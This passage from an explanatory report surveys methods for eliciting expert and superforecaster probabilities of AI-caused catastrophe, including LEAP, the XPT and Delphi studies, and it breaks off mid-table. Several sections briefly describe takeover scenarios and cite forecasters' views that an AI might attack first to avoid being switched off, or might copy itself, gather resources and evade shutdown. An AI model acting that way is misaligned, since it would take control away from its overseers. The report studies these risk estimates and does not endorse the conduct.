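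P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

The superforecasters' product for the six steps is 0.2%. If there is a 10% chance that the steps leave out something important, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from the possibility that the steps leave something out.

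The correction changes very small estimates the most. If an argument gives 0.00002%, as Thorstad's steps do, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, with a 1% risk if it is, raises the total to about 0.01%, which is 500 times higher. The correction can also lower large estimates. Someone whose chain of steps gives 77%, but who sees a 20% chance that the chain is flawed and would estimate 5% if it were, should report about 63%.

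If the argument is flawed, the disaster may still not happen, but we can no longer use the argument to estimate how likely it is. The respondent must then guess the probability directly, which decomposition was meant to avoid. The 0.68% above depends mostly on the 5%, and nothing in the six steps supports the 5%. Writing the 5% down is still an improvement, because readers can see how much it affects the answer.

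### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Decomposition is easier to defend for smaller harms that have already happened. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how criminals and others might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model splits an attack into stages from a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. The main factors in each model are the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and the damage from each successful attack.

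In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50% and the success rate to 6%, the expected damage rises to $108 million a year. It more than doubles because these moderate increases multiply.

Barrett and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if an AI system reached particular scores on two benchmarks of hacking skill. They also had language models stand in for experts, which allowed many more estimates but probably produced correlated errors, as in the survey of 241 models. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the estimates and multiplied the values to produce a range of possible damage. The results generally suggested that AI makes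 attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets. The most important factor differed between kinds of attack.

These estimates also depend on judgement, particularly about how a benchmark score translates into successful crimes. But police reports and insurance claims provide starting values for several of the factors, and researchers can compare the forecasts with later losses.

### A chain for the specimen question

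The specimen question asked for the probability that fewer than 5,000 people remain by 2100 because of AI, assuming that machines can do every task by 2050. The nested thresholds from the section on response scales make a good chain for it:

1. What is the probability that AI causes the world's population to fall by at least 10%?
2. If that happens, what is the probability that it falls by at least 90%?
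3. If that happens too, what is the probability that it falls below 5,000?

Someone who answers 5%, 20% and 30% has an overall estimate of 0.3%. The population can't fall to 5,000 without passing the other thresholds, whatever the cause, so these steps avoid the complaint that a chain has left out other routes. The elicitor can ask about causes separately, with an "other" category.

Respondents could still underestimate the probability of later steps because they fail to imagine the earlier ones happening. Before the second question, the survey should therefore ask them to describe how 800 million people might have died and what that would imply about the world's ability to save the rest. It should then show them the product of their probabilities and ask whether their direct estimate would have been higher, lower or the same. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters this question about Carlsmith's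 steps.

A random half of the panel should estimate the overall probability before seeing any steps, to give the elicitor a direct answer for comparison. Some of those who get steps should see an additional threshold at 99%. This threshold doesn't change the event, so if adding it lowers the average product of the step probabilities, the number of steps is affecting the answer.

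## Asking under stated scenarios

Scenario mapping covers several distinct futures, whereas a chain of steps follows a single route to disaster. The elicitor describes each future, asks how likely it is, and then asks how likely the catastrophe would be in that future. Most of the futures may well end without a catastrophe.

The law of total probability turns the answers into an overall estimate. For a catastrophe X and scenarios S₁ to Sₙ,

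P(X) = P(S₁) × P(X if S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(X if Sₙ)

Someone who sorts futures by how capable AI is in 2035 might answer like this:

| AI in 2035 | Probability | Risk of extinction by 2100 in that case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little better than in 2026 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Better than people at many jobs | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Better than people at every job | 20% | 10% | 2% |
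| Total | 100% | | 3.15% |

The least likely scenario contributes nearly two thirds of the total risk. The total is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. It must also lie between the lowest and highest risks in the third column, so if this person's direct estimate were 15%, one of their answers would have to change.

Adding a step to a chain of multiplied probabilities can only lower the product or leave it unchanged, so critics suspect that long chains force low answers. Scenario maps avoid this problem because the total stays the same when a consistent respondent splits one future into two. But respondents still have to imagine each future properly before they judge its risk.

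The method is easier to test on an ordinary quantity. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which averaged 39%, 47% and 14%. The economists' median forecasts for US growth in 2030 under these scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' median when they forecast growth directly. This is only approximate evidence of consistency, because this weighting is valid for averages, not medians. The researchers had also asked people who gave contradictory answers to revise them, but this barely changed the group's figures.

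Scenario maps can also show what people disagree about. Among all the experts in that study, disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 26% of the spread in forecasts for 2050, while disagreement about which scenario would happen made up less than 1%. Most of the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. Nobody has published the same breakdown for extinction forecasts. It would show whether worried and unworried experts disagree about how fast AI will advance or about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

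### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP's ninth wave

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe under two of these scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The catastrophe is an AI-caused event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for experts:

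| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

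The ratio is probably smaller for the later dates because the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. Even if progress is slow until then, very powerful systems could still be built in the 2040s, and panelists seem to expect something like that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, in which panelists made forecasts about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected them to agree by 2050. So the 2% for the slow scenario includes a lot of danger from later progress.

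The forecasts compare worlds in which progress turns out to be slow or rapid, and those worlds may differ in other ways, so the forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. For example, rapid progress might be most likely when countries are racing each other and neglecting safety. A law that slowed progress in such a world would leave the rivalry in place, so the risk might fall by less than the forecasts suggest. The institute would have to ask panelists about a specific policy to find out what they think a slowdown would achieve.

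Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave this 15% by 2100. The institute divided each person's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. The figures for rapid progress also leave roughly 5%. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress to raise the risk from AI without changing other risks much. Some panelists disputed separating AI from other causes, arguing that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

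Panelists gave much higher probabilities to much smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. These forecasts are little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because the threshold here is 50 deaths, compared with 800 million in the catastrophe question.

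The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap between scenarios when it surveyed specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Scenarios can also specify how people respond to a danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered a world with pragmatic safety measures and still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. These risks included environmental harm and inequality, so "catastrophic" covered outcomes much less severe than extinction.

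### Why these numbers don't give a total

The 10% in the table is the experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and quoting it without that condition overstates that estimate. To get an overall figure, we need to know how likely each scenario is. We also need the risk under moderate progress, which the institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give.

An earlier wave, in February 2026, supplies the weights. Karger and colleagues report that its experts gave medians of 23.7% for slow progress, 50.2% for moderate and 20% for rapid. Medians needn't add up to 100%, and these add up to 94%, so they have to be scaled up slightly. The risk under moderate progress presumably lies somewhere between the other two, which gives a range for the total:

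| Catastrophe by | Total if moderate progress is as safe as slow | Total if it is as dangerous as rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.28% | 0.77% |
| 2050 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 2100 | 3.7% | 8.0% |

More than half of the weight is on the moderate scenario, which has no risk estimate, so the total can more than double depending on the risk we assume for it. The total also depends on whose weights we use. One participant in the February wave, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave 3% to slow progress, 48% to moderate and 49% to rapid. With those weights and the same risks, the range for 2100 is 5.9% to 9.8%.

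These ranges are illustrations and can't replace totals calculated for each panelist. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 10% chance, with a 2% risk if it happens, and another gives it a 50% chance, with a 30% risk. Their contributions from rapid progress are 0.2% and 15%, which average 7.6%. Multiplying their average weight by their average risk gives only 4.8%, because the person who thinks rapid progress is more likely also thinks it is more dangerous.

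### The disputed 23%

LEAP's survey asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's November 2025 announcement of the first results, reported these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves, which the survey hadn't asked for.

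Yarrow Bouchard, who had criticised the question in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, noticed that the answers were predicted shares of panelists, not probabilities of the scenarios. In an election model, a candidate with a predicted 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who predicts that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario would write 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

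The blogger titotal then worked out how far an answer could differ from a person's belief. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The expert also thinks the panel will be slightly biased, so that 90% of its members will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will choose it if progress isn't. In a panel of 57, that means about 51 people in the first case and 11 in the second. (The post gives 49 and 13 at one point, but its results fit 51 and 11.) The expected number is

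0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 people, or 35% of the panel

This is the best answer if the score depends on the squared difference between the forecast and the result, as it did in LEAP, because the average minimises the expected squared error. If the score depended on the absolute difference, the best answer would be the median outcome. That would be 11 people, or 19%, because the expert thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

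| What the expert might take the question to be | Best answer for someone with a 23% belief |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to settle on "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", with squared-error scoring? | 35% |
| The same, with plain-error scoring? | 19% |

The 36% is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, where the panel's 90% and 20% are taken as the chances that it settles on "rapid" in the two cases.

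We can also work backwards from the published 23% to the belief behind it. titotal assumes that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it by mistake if it isn't. Under those assumptions, someone who answers 23% believes there is only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. If they expect only 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake, their belief is about 16%. If they expect no such mistakes but think only 70% of the panel will recognise rapid progress, it is about 33%. We can't tell from the published average which of these is closest.

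Bouchard illustrated the problem by imagining a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100% if answers are scored by plain error. With squared-error scoring, they should answer 51%, which is their probability of an eruption. The institute's approach therefore works if panelists will agree about what happened, and if respondents know how the answers are scored and respond accordingly. LEAP's panelists are much less likely to agree about whether AI progress was "moderate" or "rapid" than volcanologists are to agree about an eruption.

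The institute asked about the panel's vote partly because the vote will be a definite number. A forecast that progress will be rapid can't be scored objectively, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it was. Ezra Karger also argued that the question separates a person's own views from the panel's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still earn a good score by predicting how everyone else will vote. titotal accepted that scorable questions are useful but replied that this one can't reveal what such a panelist thinks. A person who answers 50% may expect a united panel and an even chance of rapid progress, or may expect panelists to choose at random.

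Some respondents also appear to have answered a different question. The text, including a description of each scenario, was three and a half pages long and didn't repeat the question at the end. The superforecaster David Mathers said afterwards that he had misread the question. If a superforecaster misread it, some of the public respondents probably did too, and nobody can tell from the answers which question each person had in mind.

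By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of a report that covered 18 questions, but the 23% was one of its most quotable numbers.

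Newer surveys ask for probabilities, but still about what a panel will decide. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match, and LEAP's eighth wave asked how likely it is that more than half of panelists will agree that AGI exists. Both questions are close to the second row of the table, so the answers can still differ from people's own beliefs. titotal suggested asking first for the person's own probability, then for the panel's most likely choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree with that person if progress really were rapid. Researchers could score the last two answers and use the first as the probability people want to know.

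### A slow scenario that wasn't very slow

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. It can also produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists could not choose a scenario with less progress. Bouchard thought the slow scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, and worried that presenting it as the minimum would make the faster scenarios seem more reasonable.

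A report author replied that the words "best matching" already cover slower worlds, so anyone who expects AI to stagnate can choose "slow". The author added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Bouchard had also complained that the announcement left out "best matching", and the institute quickly agreed to add it.

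AI's software abilities have since moved towards those in the slow scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the evaluator METR found an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours with 80% success, up from an hour and a half for the best model in April. For household robots, Bouchard cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that put reliable, general-purpose ones in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst who expected them around 2035. The slow scenario may therefore come true early for software and late for robots, so each respondent has to decide how much weight to give each part.

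The objection about anchoring applies however fast AI has actually advanced. If the slowest scenario on the list already describes substantial progress, respondents who are unsure may give higher answers, just as the other examples on a list of rare events affect estimates of extinction. Offering three scenarios may also push respondents towards giving each a third of the probability, an effect called partition dependence. The institute could test for both effects by showing a random half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI barely improves after 2025. If respondents are consistent, the probability they give it should come almost entirely from "slow", the closest match among the original three. If much of it came from "rapid", the original list had probably inflated the probability of that scenario.

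### Asking which catastrophe, given that one happens

Scenarios can also describe how a catastrophe comes about. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), contacted 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They told respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and asked for the probability of each of these explanations:

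- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from people for good.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose control over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
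- Something else.

The means for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to an equal share of 17%, and "something else" got 25%. The means were similar because respondents favoured different scenarios. Most respondents had strong opinions. Nearly nine in ten gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

The high figure for "something else" is surprising because people in the fault-tree experiment moved little of the missing probability to "all other problems". Specialists may be better at remembering what a list leaves out. Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and most of these had never been made public. In addition, 69% of respondents said they now gave the sudden takeover a lower probability than when they entered the field. A list of scenarios written in 2020 may therefore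 be a poor guide to what worries researchers a few years later.

These percentages are easy to misread because they give the probability of a war scenario if there is a catastrophe, while a scenario map requires the probability of a catastrophe if there is a war. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes an unpublished version of the results, the median respondent gave AI-related catastrophe about a 10% chance overall. If war accounts for 15% of that, the chance of a catastrophic AI-related war is 1.5%. The probability of catastrophe given an AI-related war is then 30% if such a war has a 5% chance of happening, and 10% if it has a 15% chance.

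The survey also defined a catastrophe broadly, as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has built an AI able to prevent it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had intended to count such cases but should have told respondents so. They also acknowledged problems keeping the scenarios from overlapping. Overlap makes the percentages hard to add up, because one respondent may put a future under war while another puts it under "something else".

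Another way to prevent overlap is to build scenarios from separate choices, such as whether progress is fast or slow and whether one company or many lead it. Two choices with two options each make four scenarios, and every possible future fits exactly one of them. But a researcher who commented on the survey was combining many choices with three or four options each, which made tens of millions of scenarios. No panel can estimate the risk in each, so the elicitor has to keep only the choices that would change people's estimates most.

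### Finding the events that would change people's minds

Conditional trees are a method for choosing which scenarios to ask about. An expert gives the probability of the final outcome, then names earlier events that are reasonably likely and would greatly change that estimate. The events form the branches of a tree, and each branch ends in a new estimate.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The outcome to be forecast was human extinction by 2100 because of AI, as the XPT defined it. A team of question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions with definite answers. Superforecasters then judged how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would think extinction was if that event happened.

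The study ranks events by how much uncertainty they would remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. The value of learning whether an event E has happened is the current uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty we expect to have afterwards:

value = H(P(X)) − [P(E) × H(P(X if E)) + P(not E) × H(P(X if not E))]

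Dividing this by H(P(X)) gives the share of the uncertainty that E would remove.

For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be preventing many people from using their money, voting or moving around freely. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of the original estimate came from worlds where the event occurs. If it didn't occur, the forecaster would lower the estimate to 0.05%. By the formula, learning whether it occurs would remove 25% of their uncertainty, even though the event is very unlikely.

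This event had the highest average value of any by 2030 for the eight superforecasters, at 3.6%. But the one person's 25% accounts for almost nine tenths of that average, and three of the others wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. Among later events, the highest value was 6.3%, for AI systems unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. Concerned experts, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, found it more informative to know whether, by 2070, anyone would have built an AGI with good evidence of alignment.

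Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people choose questions on those sites for interest rather than for what they reveal about extinction. The ranking of individual events is also unreliable because there were so few forecasters. The approach is promising because the events come decades before the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who want forecasters to answer groups of questions that indicate early which of several imagined futures is emerging.

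Seven of the superforecasters later used a conditional tree to map out a full set of scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues took four events, including deadly pathogens becoming feasible to make, and listed all 16 combinations of the events happening or not. Each forecaster gave every combination a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%, and estimated the extinction risk under it. They then saw the overall risk estimate that their answers implied. The group's estimate of extinction risk was 10.7 times its overall estimate if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did.

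### When a scenario becomes a story

The overall estimate from those 16 combinations was 0.94%, compared with the superforecasters' average of 0.25% in July 2023. Thinking through detailed paths to extinction may have made it seem more likely. That would fit the conjunction fallacy and the higher answers to ESPAI's loss-of-control question.

The nearly fourfold rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the seven superforecasters hadn't changed their estimates. One had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which together add 0.5 percentage points to the group's average. Most of the remaining rise probably came from averaging the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them, and from the loss of one of the original eight participants. The two who changed their estimates did so over more than half a year, during which there was plenty of news about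 AI. McCaslin and colleagues mention both the news and the exercise as possible causes, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

Detailed scenarios are also unlikely to come true exactly as written. LEAP's rapid scenario includes prize-worthy novels, robots that can help in any home, and research that takes days instead of years. If a scenario has ten such details, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Three scenarios this detailed can't cover every possible future, so their literal probabilities would add up to far less than 100%. Asking which scenario will be the best match solves this, because every future is closest to one of them.

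When a survey asks which scenario the future will most resemble, the risk estimate for each scenario should cover all the futures that match it best. Suppose the risk is 10% if rapid progress happens exactly as described, but averages 4% across all the futures closer to that scenario than to the others. If that group has a 20% probability, it contributes 0.8 percentage points to the total risk. A respondent who pictures only the detailed version will apply the 10% risk to the whole group and contribute 2 points instead. The survey should therefore remind respondents to consider the whole group when it asks about risk.

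An elicitor can measure how a scenario's details affect estimates by randomly assigning panelists to read either a full page about each scenario or one sentence with the same boundaries. A vivid page could raise estimates of both the scenario's probability and the risk within it, and the two errors multiply. If the page raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 25% and the risk within that scenario from 10% to 14%, the scenario's contribution to the total risk rises from 2% to 3.5%. A third group could read an equally detailed page in which progress is just as rapid but people keep AI under control. If that page lowers the risk estimate about as much as the first page raises it, respondents are reacting mainly to the story they were given.

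## Letting experts exchange arguments, and combining their answers

An expert who answers alone may misread the question, or may never have heard the best argument against their own view. Talking to other experts can help with both, but it can also make the answers worse, because people tend to defer to the most senior or most stubborn person. Elicitors therefore use set procedures that let experts share arguments while limiting the pressure to agree.

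### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire privately and give their reasons, without ever meeting. The organisers then send everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for a total of two or three rounds. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a famous professor's guess carries no extra weight, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. The repetition also clears up cases where people gave different numbers only because they understood a definition differently.

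People can still follow the crowd when answers are anonymous. Someone who said 30%, and then sees that nearly everyone else said about 1%, may drop to 5% having learned only that their view is unusual. An elicitor can check for this by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons and the other half only the numbers. If the people who see only the numbers move as far as those who see only the reasons, the arguments are adding little.

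The IDEA protocol adds an open discussion between two private answers. Its name stands for its steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert researches the question, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how sure they are (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers. The group compares evidence, looks for reasons why each answer might be wrong, and checks that everyone read the question in the same way.
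3. Estimate. Everyone answers again, in private.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the final answers with a formula, so nobody has to agree with anybody.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef that were not yet known, such as how many turtles would strand and how warm the water would get. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and scored their answers when the data came in. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and both improved in the second round, partly because the discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording. Scientists measure these quantities regularly, so the result supports the procedure in general but doesn't show that it works for estimating the probability of extinction.

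*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends live video calls for the discussion, because experts engage less when they exchange comments by email. It also suggests a practice question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, so that experts learn the format before they answer the real questions.

It is unclear what the lowest and highest plausible values mean for a one-off event, because a probability of extinction has no true value that could later turn out to lie inside or outside the range. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this criticism in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. They note that many people defend the ranges as a way to make experts think harder about their best estimate, but add that this needs more research.

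In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts agree on a single probability distribution instead of having a formula combine their answers. They first write down private judgements. A facilitator then leads them towards agreement by asking what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts don't have to adopt the resulting distribution as their own belief. Agreeing through discussion guards against a weakness of formulas, which give an answer based on a misunderstanding as much weight as a well-supported one.

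The method depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop confident speakers from dominating. It also works less well for some disputes. If half the group says 20% and the other half says 0.1%, they disagree about what an impartial observer would believe, and any agreed number would hide that disagreement. Hemming and colleagues warn more generally against assuming that an elicitation should aim for consensus.

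### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks to humanity. It had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise their own forecasts once more.

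The Forecasting Research Institute paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that persuaded others or improved their forecasts. For events after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
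| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap also appears in their forecasts of the smaller catastrophe, where the ratio is nearly six.

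In the teams' written arguments, sceptics pointed out that killing everyone would be very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. That is a reason to think a catastrophe would stop short of extinction, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters thought the catastrophe itself so much less likely. For the catastrophe itself, sceptics expected people to regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that handing over control would be too efficient to resist, that an AI might attack first to avoid being switched off, and that it would need to succeed only once.

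*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" after participants exchanged arguments for four months. The institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will embarrass them in their lifetimes. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and also overestimated how worried other people would be. The first finding could also come from people sincerely expecting a few quiet years followed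 by a disaster. The second is harder to explain in another way, though people can misjudge others' opinions and still be right about AI.

Some participants also blamed the format. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted calls in which people could dig into their assumptions, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints are plausible and fit the advice from Jiang and colleagues about email.

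The two groups also differed in ways that argument was unlikely to change. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19% for the superforecasters. If the experts who left were more open to persuasion than those who stayed, forecasts would have moved less in the tournament than if all the experts had stayed.

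Although the groups disagreed about the probability, both gave AI the largest share when Hadshar's colleagues asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among ways of reducing existential risks. Superforecasters ranked AI second, behind nuclear war, only when they were asked, after the tournament, how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

### Where the two camps differ

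To test whether people needed more time and better conversations, the institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, for an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year.

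That definition is very strict, so the researchers also asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years. The medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap in percentage points grew.

Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their estimates barely changed. He takes this as evidence against the idea that people disagree because they haven't listened to each other.

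He had hoped that the groups had different expectations for the next few years, because then it would soon be clear who was right. The researchers collected short-term questions and asked how each possible answer would change people's estimates. Learning the answer to the best question by 2030 would narrow the gap of roughly 25 points (Karger's figure for the two groups) by only about one point on average.

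For example, one question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it did happen, the concerned group would become more worried too, so the groups would remain far apart.

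The groups disagreed about the more distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But when the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

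The thousand-year question extended the deadline, but it also counted AI halving the population and making life much worse, which is far short of extinction. Broadening the outcome alone can raise the sceptics' answer eightfold, as the question about 60% of humanity shows, so the thousand-year answers don't establish that the two groups disagree only about timing. A survey after the XPT gives better evidence about timing because it kept the outcome fixed. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 6% and 7%. Extending the deadline by a century cut the ratio between their answers from six to just over two, so timing seems to account for much of the disagreement.

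Karger also sees a difference in general outlook, since XPT participants who were more worried about AI tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war too. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do, and facts about AI won't settle that disagreement.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often end in a clear change of mind either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

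### At least 10%, for 18 risks

A June 2026 Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, produced much higher estimates than the XPT, even though they covered a much shorter period. In it, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. They rated only risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw anonymous comments and histograms of everyone's ratings.

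If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are some of the highest:

| Risk | No new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
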